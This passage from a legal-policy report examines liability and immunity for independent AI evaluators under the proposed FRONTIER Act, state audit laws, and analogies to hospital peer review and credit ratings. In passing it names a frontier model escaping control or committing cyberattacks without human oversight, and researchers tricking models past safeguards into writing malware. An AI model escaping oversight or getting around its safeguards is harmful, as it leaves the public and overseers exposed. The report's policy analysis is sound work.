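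The IVO judges whether the developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are good enough to control catastrophic risk, including risk from models that the developer uses only internally. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to one of two results in a single incident:

- death or serious injury to more than 50 people
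- more than $1 billion in property damage

The model must also have helped someone develop or release a chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapon, committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.

The safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Developers still choose their own capability thresholds, but an IVO could report that a threshold is too high or that the tests for it are too weak.

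At least every six months, the IVO reports simultaneously to the Under Secretary and the developer. A senior IVO official must certify that each report is accurate and omits nothing material. If the IVO concludes that new information undermines an earlier favorable finding, it must file a supplemental report within seven days.

The bill does not require a developer to get the IVO's approval before releasing a model. The IVO's role is therefore to report, and an injured person would find it harder to argue that the IVO's mistake allowed the release.

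### From a referral to a suspension

If an IVO determines that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary then decides whether to suspend or restrict the model:

1. The Secretary can issue a provisional order after a preliminary determination. The developer first gets a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The order lasts at most 45 days.
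2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The Secretary can then issue a final order, with written findings, for 90 days at a time.

A developer that disobeys faces a penalty of up to $10 million a day. It can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., but it cannot normally challenge a provisional order unless a final order follows. If a provisional order based on a false alarm expired, the developer might never get a court to review it, which would give the developer more reason to sue the IVO that raised the alarm.

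### The immunity and its one exception

Section 5(q) makes an IVO immune from suit under federal and state law for all claims for loss "relating to" the materialization of a catastrophic risk. The IVO must have held a license when it assessed the model. This immunity is stronger than the *Yearsley* defense for government contractors, which is not an immunity from suit. An IVO that lost its immunity argument before trial could probably appeal immediately, which a contractor normally cannot do.

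The only exception is a federal claim for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct. Several rules make that claim difficult:

- **Proof.** The claimant must prove both the misconduct and causation by clear and convincing evidence.
- **Compliance.** An IVO has not committed willful misconduct if it acted consistently with its duties under the bill and with the Under Secretary's regulations, guidelines and recommendations.
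- **Discovery.** The claimant cannot demand the IVO's internal documents until the IVO has had a chance to seek dismissal. If it does so, the claimant must wait until the judge has ruled.

The discovery rule could end many cases early, because a claimant would have to describe the misconduct convincingly without seeing the IVO's emails. The developer publishes only a redacted copy of each assessment report, and the bill exempts the government's copies from freedom of information requests. A family might have to get evidence like the Brumadinho engineer's message to colleagues from a whistleblower, a criminal investigation or a separate suit against the developer.

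### A standard from vaccine law

The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from the PREP Act of 2005, which protects companies that supply vaccines and other countermeasures in a public health emergency. The defendant's conduct must meet all three parts of the definition:

1. It was intentional and meant to achieve a wrongful purpose.
2. The defendant knew that it had no legal or factual justification.
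3. It disregarded a known or obvious risk so great that the harm would very probably outweigh the benefit.

The PREP Act specifies that this standard is harder to meet than negligence or recklessness.

Suppose an IVO's staff know that a broken tool made a model look harmless, but sign a favorable report because the developer has threatened to hire a competitor. They probably know they have no justification. It is less clear whether they have a wrongful purpose, because the IVO could say it only wanted to keep a client. The claimant would reply that the IVO meant to deceive the government.

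The third part fits AI catastrophes badly because many are unlikely but enormous. If the staff thought there was a 5 percent chance that somebody would use the model for mass killing, the IVO could argue that harm was not highly probable. The claimant could answer that a 5 percent chance of thousands of deaths outweighs the benefits of almost any model. A court would have to decide whether the definition allows that calculation.

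The PREP Act also created a fund to compensate people seriously injured by a covered product, whereas the FRONTIER Act has no fund for victims of a wrongly cleared model. The PREP Act expressly protects a company's employees, but section 5(q) of the FRONTIER Act mentions only the IVO, so it is uncertain whether a victim could sue the official who signed the report.

### Testing the immunity on four claims

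| Claim | Is the IVO immune under the July bill? |
|---|---|
| A family loses a relative in an attack that kills 60 people | Yes, unless the family proves willful misconduct |
| A company loses a $200 million factory in an attack that destroys $1.5 billion of property | Yes, even if the IVO committed willful misconduct |
| A patient suffers brain damage in an attack that seriously injures nobody else | Apparently not |
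| A developer loses profits because of a false alarm | Apparently not |

No published legal analysis of the last two readings is confirmed, and courts will not rule on the wording unless it becomes law.

Suppose a licensed verification organization carelessly missed a model's ability to help make a nerve agent, and someone was killed as a result. The victim's family could not sue the organization for negligence, or even for recklessness, but could still sue the developer, which gets no immunity under the bill.

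The exception covers only death and serious physical injury, so after a catastrophe the company could not sue an IVO that had invented its test results. The bill would therefore remove even the fraud claim that *Ultramares* left open. The immunity also seems to cover claims by the company's insurer and by a developer that has paid the victims and wants the IVO to contribute. It might bar claims by investors whose shares fell, because those claims could relate to the catastrophe even though the bill does not count lost share value towards the $1 billion.

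The patient could sue for negligence under section 324A of the *Restatement*, because an attack that seriously injures one person and does less than $1 billion of property damage is not a catastrophe as the bill defines it. The IVO might argue that the risk of a mass attack partly materialized when criminals attacked one hospital. A court would probably reject that argument, because accepting it would make the numbers in the definition almost pointless.

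These numbers create an odd cutoff. If an attack injures 50 people, each with $20 million in damages, the IVO could face $1 billion in negligence claims. If it injures a 51st person, the IVO is immune from all of those claims unless someone proves willful misconduct.

Lawyers could also argue about how to count the victims. Suppose criminals use one model to attack 30 hospitals over a month and seriously injure three people at each. The IVO is immune if the attacks count as a single incident with 90 victims, but not if each attack is a separate incident. A family that sues early may not know how many other people were hurt.

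The word "foreseeable" could be awkward for the IVO, because to claim immunity it would have to argue that the disaster was foreseeable, which a negligence claimant normally has to prove. If the court found that the disaster was unforeseeable, the IVO would lose its immunity but would probably defeat the negligence claim anyway.

If a false alarm harms a developer, the immunity does not apply, because no catastrophic risk has materialized. A developer with $5 billion in revenue over three years averages about $4.6 million a day, so a provisional order that stopped all its sales for 45 days would cost it about $205 million in revenue. The Federal Tort Claims Act's misrepresentation exception would probably prevent the developer from recovering that loss from the government.

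The IVO would still have good defenses. It could argue that the Secretary's decision caused the loss. It could also argue that the duty to refer depends on what the IVO determined, not on whether that determination was correct, so it should not be liable under state law for making the referral. The developer could answer that it was suing over careless testing before the referral. The bill does not forbid a liability cap in the contract between an IVO and a developer, and the IVO would have a strong reason to ask for one.

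Another gap concerns people injured abroad. The immunity applies to claims under federal and state law, so it would not stop a patient in Toronto from suing the IVO in Canada under Canadian law.

### Evaluators without a license

Many of the people who test models against capability thresholds would get no immunity. The bill requires "large" developers, a bigger group with lower revenue and spending cutoffs, to explain how they use third parties to assess whether a model will exceed their thresholds. It also requires them to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow their own frameworks. Neither the third parties nor the auditors have to be licensed IVOs, and section 5(q) does not protect them if they aren't. METR's work at Anthropic would have no protection unless METR obtained a license.

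It is unclear whether the immunity covers subcontractors. An IVO can hire a specialist, for example to test a model's knowledge of biology, and the specialist then "shall stand in the place of" the IVO. The specialist could argue that it therefore has the IVO's immunity too. But the bill follows those words with a list of obligations, and the immunity depends on holding a license. A careful specialist would ask the IVO for an indemnity before starting work.

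### Losing the license

An IVO that is immune from damages can still lose its license. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license if the IVO's plan for assessing models was materially misleading, if the IVO departed from that plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, if it lost its independence from the AI industry, or if its methods became obsolete.

The Under Secretary would also have to revoke the license if models that the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The IVO could keep it only by showing two things:

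- It had reported the weakness and recommended adequate fixes.
- The safeguards failed because the developer did not make those fixes, and not because of any fault in the IVO's own work.

This rule can apply even when an IVO has been careful. Suppose an IVO tests a model thoroughly, and a year later researchers discover a new prompting method that reveals a dangerous ability. On the plain wording, the IVO could lose its license, although it would win a negligence suit on the same facts because no competent evaluator would have found the ability in time.

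The license rule penalizes missed dangers but does not require revocation for a false alarm alone. The bill still allows some lawsuits, including claims over false alarms.

Revocation would be a severe penalty because so few developers are large enough to need an IVO. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly making material misrepresentations, but its penalties of up to $1 million a day apply to developers. An IVO employee who knowingly lied in a report to the Under Secretary could also be prosecuted under the general federal law against false statements, which carries up to five years in prison.

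### From the June draft to the December revision

The bill grew out of a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered on June 4. It is unconfirmed whether that draft already contained the immunity. The July bill turned one part of the draft into legislative text, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Trahan said that she and her colleagues had worked with Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, to address the group's criticisms of the draft.

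The July bill would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in several areas, including outside audits. It would have left general laws in place, so a patient or developer whose claim fell outside the immunity could still have sued under state negligence or contract law.

On November 19 Trahan released a section-by-section summary of a revised bill and promised the full text later, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* on December 4 that the revision still relies on IVOs but does not override stronger state laws. Trahan was still talking to Obernolte, who had not formally joined the new version. It is unconfirmed whether the revision keeps, changes or drops the immunity. H.R. 9925 itself will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it passes first.

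### The SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts

Two rival proposals would change who evaluates the models and what happens after a finding. Neither proposal's treatment of an evaluator's own liability has been confirmed.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. The Secretary of Commerce could block a dangerous model. Without a special rule, a person injured by a wrongly cleared model would have to sue the United States under the Federal Tort Claims Act. The draft would also require models to meet government safety standards. If those standards prescribed exact tests, *Berkovitz* would make such a suit easier.

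The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would give victims less reason to sue an evaluator, as long as the developer could pay. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

Senator Adam Schiff of California announced the MONITOR Act on December 3. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and like the FRONTIER Act it relies on IVOs. If an IVO's clearance became a practical condition of approval, a victim could argue more convincingly that the IVO's mistake put the model on the market. A false alarm could also keep a new model off the market entirely, giving the developer more to sue over. IVOs would therefore need protection from both kinds of claim more than they do under the July FRONTIER bill.

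Evaluators may need legal protection before any of these bills becomes law. Hashim and colleagues also report that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. No federal immunity for those auditors has been confirmed, so for now they would have to rely on contracts and insurance.

### Arguments for and against the immunity

Public debate has mostly concerned other parts of the bill. Fathom, which promotes independent verification organizations (IVOs), praised the bill for trying to build a competitive market of them. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), was more reserved. Neither group is confirmed to have taken a position on the immunity.

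The best argument for immunity is that no IVO could pay for a catastrophe. Immunity would cost the victims in the $1 billion example only the $11 million they recovered, and evaluators might accept work they would otherwise refuse. The developer, which controls the model and usually has far more money, would remain liable. Supporters can also argue that a technical regulator is better than a jury at judging an IVO's methods, and that the threat of losing its license gives an IVO a strong reason to be careful.

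The argument about money is weaker for large firms such as Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators. If a company of that size obtained a license and carelessly cleared a model, the immunity could keep victims from recovering billions of dollars that the company was able to pay. The bill does not require IVOs to carry insurance, so it does not guarantee victims even the modest sum a small evaluator's policy would provide.

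Critics can also question whether licensing adequately replaces lawsuits. Revoking a license doesn't compensate victims, and it depends on an Under Secretary who approved the IVO's methods and may be reluctant to admit a mistake. The developer also hires the IVO, which gives the IVO a reason to please it. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. The bill requires IVOs to keep their reports and supporting material for at least five years, but under its discovery rule many victims might never see them.

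The immunity for deliberate wrongdoing is the hardest part to defend. Honest evaluators may need protection from ruinous claims over mistakes, but not from claims that they invented results. Congress could let companies sue for property damage caused by willful misconduct, as injured people already can, without exposing IVOs to negligence claims after a catastrophe.

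## State laws and other designs for protecting evaluators

No state is confirmed to have enacted an immunity like the one in the July FRONTIER bill. California and Illinois passed laws about outside AI auditors in 2026, but neither decided who pays when an auditor gets a finding wrong. The state bills that do change liability are mainly designed to protect developers.

### California drops its presumption

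Under the 2025 versions of California's SB 813, the attorney general would have designated private certifiers, and a developer sued over a certified model could have used the certificate as a defense. A later version replaced this defense with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Plaintiffs in negligence cases normally have to prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption's value would have depended on how hard it was to rebut.

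Legislators removed the presumption before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 9, 2026. The enacted text, Chapter 179 in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for designating IVOs. Developers don't have to use one. The law contains two rules about liability:

- Failing to comply with a standard under the new law does not create liability by itself.
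- If somebody sues over harm from the development, modification or use of an AI model, an audit that followed such a standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

The second rule mainly concerns developers and companies that use AI. If the hospital patient sued the developer, the developer could show the jury a favorable audit, and the patient could argue that the audit was poor. The rule probably does not cover a suit against the auditor. An auditor could still cite its compliance with the state's standard as evidence of reasonable care, as any professional could under ordinary negligence law.

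Newsom signed a second bill, AB 1405 (Chapter 178), on the same day. From January 1, 2029, it allows only registered auditors to carry out AI audits of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Checking whether a developer followed its published safety framework would probably count as such an audit, but testing whether a model can write malware might not, unless the test was part of such a check.

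Registered auditors must follow recognized industry standards where suitable ones exist, assign competent staff, and keep the documents that support their results for at least ten years. Their reports must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access they had. An auditor that breaks these rules can lose its registration, and the agency can refer it to the attorney general. The law gives auditors no immunity.

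AB 1405 could make a careless auditor easier to sue. California courts can presume negligence when a defendant violates a statute and causes the kind of harm the statute was meant to prevent, to a person it was meant to protect. SB 813's rule about failing to comply with a standard covers only standards under that law, and AB 1405 has no similar rule. The ten-year records requirement could also give the patient the test logs needed to prove that a full test would have found the dangerous ability. But the duty to disclose gaps helps a careful auditor.

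Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she expected the two laws to be a first step towards "more required or expected audits". If she is right, auditors' liability will affect many more companies than the few that now test frontier models.

### Protecting the developer can expose the certifier

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a stronger protection for developers. A government commission would license private certifiers, and developers could volunteer for certification. A certified developer would have a safe harbor from all tort claims over harm caused by people who misuse its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball compares developers to phone companies, which fraud victims cannot sue just because the fraudster used a phone. He also warns that judges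 and juries without technical expertise would otherwise set the first safety standards for AI.

In the hospital example, criminals misused the model, so the patient could not sue a certified developer that had been merely careless. If the criminals could not be found, the certifier might be the only party left to sue. Ball's proposal would let the commission revoke a negligent certifier's license but does not address the certifier's liability to victims, so ordinary tort law would apply.

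In the earlier example of the patient's damages, the evaluator could have to pay $13.2 million but could then recover $8.4 million from the developer, leaving a final cost of $4.8 million. If the safe harbor also blocked the evaluator's claim against the developer, and the shares of fault stayed the same, the evaluator would bear the full $13.2 million.

Under Ball's plan, a certifier that lost its license could also face claims from its other clients. Revocation would remove the safe harbor from every developer the certifier has certified, including those whose models caused no harm. Ball intends this to discourage developers from choosing the most lenient certifier. But a developer that lost its protection because of a bad certificate issued to a competitor might sue the certifier for breach of contract.

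Ball also suggests a narrower version in which the full safe harbor applies only to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage. Above that level, the developer would have only a presumption of reasonable care, or no protection. This would fit certifiers' finances better, since victims most need the developer's money after a very large disaster.

### Illinois, New York and Massachusetts

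Illinois passed the first US law requiring outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on July 6 (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). From January 1, 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law and with their own safety frameworks.

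The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* makes developers, not auditors, liable for civil penalties, and only the attorney general can sue to collect them. The law creates no new right for private people to sue, but it preserves the rights they already have. It does not address auditors' liability, so ordinary tort law applies. Because a lead auditor must sign and certify the results, a claimant might try to sue that person as well as the audit firm.

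Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify as auditors at first. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence. If qualified auditors are scarce, they could demand a liability cap and an indemnity from the developer.

New York's existing frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, has no audit requirement. The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), introduced on July 29, would add one. A verifier would report each year on whether the developer had followed its framework and whether its public statements about catastrophic risk were consistent with the verifier's findings. The bill does not mention the verifier's liability, so ordinary tort law would apply.

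The New York verifier would have to publish a summary itself, so a claimant could cite the *Restatement*'s rule on public duties to provide information. But a bank that had only read the summary would probably still lose, because New York courts follow the stricter near-privity rule. The developer might have a stronger claim. If the verifier wrongly reported that the developer had misled the public, the developer could sue for defamation, subject to the usual defenses for speech.

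Massachusetts is considering the rules that would most directly affect capability evaluations. *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment to an economic development bill, would require large developers to hire outside evaluators at least once every 120 days. The evaluators would assess each type of catastrophic risk and how far the developer's models could automate AI research. They would also have to state whether they disagreed with the developer's risk report, and publish their findings. The amendment does not address the evaluators' liability, so ordinary tort law would again apply.

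The amendment also forbids evaluators from being financially dependent on the developer, although the developer may pay them a market rate. This rule could make it difficult for developers to indemnify evaluators. An evaluator with $4 million in assets that relied on the developer to cover a $100 million claim would depend on the developer for survival, and the attorney general might object.

The Massachusetts Senate passed its version of the bill on July 24, but the House version has no AI provisions. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that negotiators from the two chambers have had the bill since July 30. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass a final version by January 5, 2027.

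### Ohio, Minnesota and an ambiguous presumption

Ohio and Minnesota legislators have proposed versions of the protection that California dropped. Under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, the attorney general would license IVOs to verify that AI models and applications control particular risks. If a verified model then injured someone or damaged property through one of those risks, the court would presume that the defendant was not liable.

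This presumption would be much harder to overcome than an ordinary presumption of reasonable care. A claimant would need clear and convincing evidence of specific misconduct, such as recklessness or hiding known risks from the IVO, and would have to prove that the misconduct caused the injury. Carelessness would not be enough unless it amounted to one of the listed failures. Minnesota's *SF 4636* (2026) contains a similar presumption but does not specify what evidence would rebut it.

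Neither the Ohio nor the Minnesota bill mentions claims against IVOs, but an IVO might argue that the presumption protects it too, because both texts cover any civil action for personal injury or property damage caused by a verified model. If that argument succeeded, a careless IVO could use its own mistaken verification as a defense. California's 2025 text, by contrast, covered suits "against a developer".

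A court might reject that argument in Ohio, because only a developer or another company using the model could commit most of the misconduct on the bill's list against an IVO. Minnesota's bill has no such list, so its meaning is less clear. If the presumption does not cover IVOs, ordinary tort law applies to them, and victims who cannot sue the developer have more reason to sue the IVO.

Even a careful IVO could lose its license, as under the July FRONTIER bill. Both state bills would require officials to revoke the license if a model the IVO had verified caused a material harm of the type the IVO was meant to prevent, though officials could first give the IVO a chance to fix the problem.

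Ohio's bill will lapse at the end of 2026 unless the legislature passes it. No later action on Minnesota's bill has been confirmed. Virginia has only ordered a study.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Evaluator's own liability |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law | Not addressed, ordinary tort law |
| California AB 1405 | Law, registration required from 2029 | No immunity, duties that claimants could cite |
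| Illinois SB 315 | Law, audits from 2028 | Not addressed, existing remedies preserved |
| New York A. 11636 | Proposal | Not addressed, ordinary tort law |
| Massachusetts Senate text | Proposal, in negotiation | Not addressed, ordinary tort law |
| Ohio HB 628 | Proposal | Not addressed directly, presumption might apply |
| Minnesota SF 4636 | Proposal | Not addressed directly, presumption might apply |
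| Virginia | Study only | None |

### Researchers who test without permission

Many people test AI models without an invitation from the developer. Terms of service often forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, so researchers who try may lose their accounts or be sued, even if their findings are accurate. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith safety research that followed rules for disclosing flaws responsibly.

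Researchers still need these promises. In October 2024 the US government declined to create a copyright exemption for researchers who bypass the technical controls on generative AI. A later paper by Longpre and colleagues, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), called for standardized flaw reports and for disclosure programs that include a safe harbor. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programs for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbor for AI research that developers can adopt.

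All of these proposals concern how researchers get their results, not whether the results are right. Suppose a researcher tricks a model into writing malware, misreads the output, and wrongly reports that the model has crossed a capability threshold. The safe harbor would stop the developer from suing over how the researcher tested the model, but not from suing for injurious falsehood if the report drove customers away. If an evaluator instead mistakenly cleared a model, the safe harbor would not stop a bank that relied on the clearance from suing. An invited evaluator such as METR already has permission to test, so a safe harbor of this kind would add little protection.

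### How US hospitals judge their doctors

Like AI evaluators, hospital committees that review doctors' work can err in either direction, by suspending a competent surgeon or keeping a dangerous one. In the early 1980s Timothy Patrick, a surgeon in Astoria, Oregon, sued local doctors who had taken part in a review of his work, alleging that they wanted to get rid of a competitor. A jury awarded him $650,000 in antitrust damages, and the judge tripled the amount as the law required. Congress worried that such verdicts would discourage doctors from judging one another, and passed the Health Care Quality Improvement Act in 1986.

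The Act protects reviewers from damages under most federal and state laws if their decision meets four conditions:

1. They reasonably believed that it would improve the quality of care.
2. They made a reasonable effort to find out the facts.
3. They gave the doctor notice and a hearing, or used another fair procedure.
4. They reasonably believed that the facts they had found justified the decision.

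Courts presume that reviewers met these conditions, and the doctor has to prove otherwise. A doctor who brings a frivolous or unreasonable claim and loses may have to pay the reviewers' legal fees. Doctors can still bring civil rights claims or ask a court to reverse the decision.

A case from Dallas shows how strong this protection is. In 1998 a hospital restricted the work of Lawrence Poliner, a cardiologist, for less than a month while colleagues reviewed 44 of his cases. A jury awarded him more than $360 million, which the trial judge reduced. In *Poliner v. Texas Health Systems* (2008), the Fifth Circuit overturned the award because the reviewers had acted reasonably on what they knew. It did not matter what their motives were or whether their concerns later proved wrong. But the lawsuit, which Poliner filed in 2000, had taken eight years.

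The Act does not limit patients' claims for negligent treatment, and in *Larson v. Wasemiller* (2007) the Minnesota Supreme Court let a patient sue a hospital for carelessly allowing a surgeon to operate there. A hospital can therefore face damages for missing a danger but would seldom have to pay for a false alarm.

A similar law for AI evaluators would fit the case where a scoring error delayed the developer's release for 60 days. The law would protect the evaluator if it had checked its results and given the developer a short time to correct factual mistakes, but not if it had ignored the developer's warning that the scoring software was broken. A negligence claim already requires something close to this, but the law would also protect the evaluator against defamation and interference claims, and the developer would risk paying the evaluator's legal fees.

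Critics of the Act say that hospitals can use a review to punish a doctor who complains or competes, because courts pay little attention to motive. An AI evaluator funded by a rival developer could misuse its rulings in the same way. A developer might also use a hearing to delay a warning. The Act deals with delay by letting hospitals suspend a doctor immediately and hold the hearing afterwards if waiting could endanger patients.

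### Drafting a protection for evaluators

Limiting protection to licensed evaluators makes it easy to tell who has it and lets the state revoke it. But it would leave out unlicensed groups and independent researchers, who may be the first to find a danger. A legislature could instead protect anyone who reports a danger to a public authority, and protect published findings only if the evaluator is independent and discloses its funding. The statute should also cover employees and subcontractors, whose protection under the July FRONTIER bill is uncertain.

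**Which errors it covers.** The hospital law suggests protecting adverse findings more than clearances. This is reasonable because a developer can limit its losses by contract and a hospital patient cannot. However, one report can contain both kinds of finding, as METR's November review of Anthropic did. Defining the protection by the type of loss would be simpler. A statute could bar claims for delayed sales, needless safeguards and a lower valuation, but allow claims for death, injury and damaged property.

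If good faith requires only honesty, a careless evaluator keeps its protection. Also requiring reasonable effort gives evaluators a reason to check their work, but lets developers litigate whether the effort was reasonable. A legislature could reduce these disputes by listing specific steps, such as fixing the pass mark before testing, keeping the logs and disclosing missing evidence. TÜV SÜD's engineers at Brumadinho would have failed the first requirement. The statute would also have to let judges dismiss weak claims early, since a small evaluator might not survive a case as long as Poliner's.

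A legislature that protects evaluators from injury claims should keep developers fully liable so that victims can still be compensated. Combining evaluator protection with Ohio's presumption for developers could leave a patient with nobody to sue. Alternatively, a legislature could make evaluators liable only up to the limit of a compulsory insurance policy and developers liable for the rest.

A compensation fund would avoid arguments about fault. Ball notes that the federal program for vaccine injuries delivers an estimated 85 percent of its money to victims, compared with about half in tort cases. But if five developers each paid $50 million a year into an AI fund, it would take four years to collect enough to cover a single attack that caused $1 billion in damage. The government would have to guarantee the difference until then.

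## Whether liability makes evaluators reluctant to report danger

Proposals to protect evaluators are based on the assumption that fear of lawsuits changes what they report. Whether it makes them report less danger or more depends on which mistake would harm them more, which varies by type of evaluator. The table compares five types under US law, assuming the mistake is honest but careless.

| Evaluator | Exposure for a false alarm | Exposure for a missed danger |
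|---|---|---|
| Private evaluator under contract | Moderate. The developer can sue, but a cap usually limits what it recovers | High for injuries, because the cap does not bind strangers. Lower for financial losses, since most readers cannot establish a duty of care |
| Unpaid publisher with no contract | Low damages, because free-speech law protects most honest mistakes, but possibly high legal costs | Low for financial losses, uncertain for injuries |
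| Licensed IVO under the July FRONTIER bill | Moderate. Lost profits apparently fall outside the immunity, though a contract can cap them | Very low after a catastrophe, high after a smaller attack. Either could cost it its license |
| Government institute | Very low. The Federal Tort Claims Act excludes most such claims | Low, unless the institute broke a mandatory rule |
| Government contractor | Much like a private evaluator, with a defense if it followed instructions | Low under an exact protocol, high if it chose its own methods |

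The contract evaluator could owe far more for a missed danger than for a false alarm. The July bill would reverse this for an IVO after a catastrophe. A government institute such as CAISI faces little risk from either kind of claim, so its budget and political pressure probably influence its findings more than lawsuits do.

### When a self-interested evaluator reports danger

Suppose an evaluator believes there is a probability p that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Allowing for the chance that nobody sues, it expects a false alarm to cost it F on average and a missed danger to cost it M on average.

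If the evaluator reports danger, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. If it clears the model, its expected cost is pM. An evaluator that cared only about its own costs would report danger when clearing the model costs more:

pM > (1 − p)F

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed danger would cost the evaluator nine times as much as a false alarm, it reports danger whenever it thinks the chance that the model is over the threshold is above 10 percent, even if the model is probably below it. If the two costs are equal, the cutoff is 50 percent. As the cost of a missed danger approaches zero, the cutoff approaches 100 percent, and the evaluator reports only dangers it is practically certain of.

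*Federal Judge Ideology and the Converging Reporting Incentives* (Gu, Simunic and Hui, 2018) applies the same model to financial auditors, with M as the probability of a lawsuit multiplied by the wealth the auditor could lose. A rich auditor should therefore warn sooner than a poor one that faces the same chance of a lawsuit.

The largest possible award is a poor guide to M. Take an evaluator with $4 million in assets, no insurance and a contract that caps its liability to the developer at $400,000. If it pays the full cap after one false alarm in ten, F is $40,000. It could lose all its assets over a missed danger, but only if somebody misuses the model and a victim then proves that careful testing would have prevented the harm. If this happens after one missed danger in 100, M is also $40,000 and the cutoff is 50 percent. If it happens after nine in 100, M is $360,000 and the cutoff falls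 to 10 percent.

Without the cap, a developer that could prove a loss of $9.33 million might recover the whole $4 million. That would raise F to $400,000 and, with M at $40,000, put the cutoff at 91 percent. The cap therefore affects what the evaluator reports as well as what it pays.

The best cutoff for the public depends on everyone's losses. Suppose a false alarm costs the developer $9.33 million, and a missed danger has a 5 percent chance of leading to a $1 billion attack, for an expected loss of $50 million. If nobody else loses anything, the best cutoff is about 16 percent. An evaluator using this cutoff would often raise false alarms, so frequent false alarms don't prove that liability has distorted its judgment.

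### Lost contracts and reputation

A developer that dislikes a finding can hire someone else next time, and it may do so even if the finding is correct. If C is the business the evaluator expects to lose after any adverse finding, the cutoff becomes:

p > (F + C) / (F + M)

Gu and colleagues count lost clients only as a cost of false alarms. This makes sense for auditors who warn that a company may fail, because a client that fails has no more work to offer. But an AI developer would still be in business after a correct adverse finding, so the evaluator could lose future work by reporting it. The developer can also refuse further access to an unpaid evaluator such as Transluce.

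Reputation can affect both F and M. An evaluator that clears a model shortly before a disaster may never get another client, which increases M. One that repeatedly raises false alarms may lose its readers' trust, which increases F. The table below uses arbitrary units and includes reputation in F and M.

| Situation | F | M | C | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A missed danger costs nine times as much as a false alarm | 1 | 9 | 0 | 10% |
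| Both mistakes cost the same | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| A missed danger costs almost nothing | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 99% |
| As in the first row, but the developer may leave | 1 | 9 | 3 | 40% |
| The same, but a missed danger would also ruin the evaluator's reputation | 1 | 19 | 3 | 20% |
| Lost business costs as much as a missed danger | 1 | 9 | 9 | 100% |

If C is greater than M, a purely self-interested evaluator never reports danger, even when certain of it. Real evaluators also care about being right and about public safety, and they can give an intermediate finding, as METR did when it called it "plausible" that Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold. This model of self-interest is still useful because it predicts how a change in the law should shift evaluators' findings, and researchers have measured such shifts in other professions.

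### Credit ratings after 2010

After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 increased the legal risks for credit rating agencies. Investors suing an agency for securities fraud now had to show only that it had knowingly or recklessly failed to conduct a reasonable investigation. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could also punish agencies more easily. Investors and regulators seldom complain when a company with a poor rating survives, so these penalties mainly threaten ratings that prove too favorable. In the model, the law increased M but not F.

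*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) examined 26,625 ratings of US corporate bonds from January 2006 to May 2012. It counted a rating below investment grade as a false warning if the bond did not default within a year. Among companies in similar financial condition, the odds of a false warning were 1.84 times as high after the law as before it.

Investors also reacted less to the agencies' downgrades after the law. A downgraded bond's price fell by an average of 0.65 percent, compared with 1.02 percent before. Developers and governments might similarly start to ignore an AI evaluator that warned too readily.

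The unadjusted share of ratings that were false warnings fell from 44.8 to 39.2 percent as the economy recovered. The increase appears only after adjusting for companies' finances and market conditions. False warnings also rose after the 2001 recession, so agencies may simply become more cautious after a downturn.

A comparison between industries gives better evidence that the law mattered. The researchers reasoned that Moody's and S&P had the most valuable reputations to protect in industries where their rival Fitch had a small market share. In those industries, the odds of a false warning rose to about 8 times their earlier level, compared with 1.35 times elsewhere. The researchers found no such pattern after the 2001 recession.

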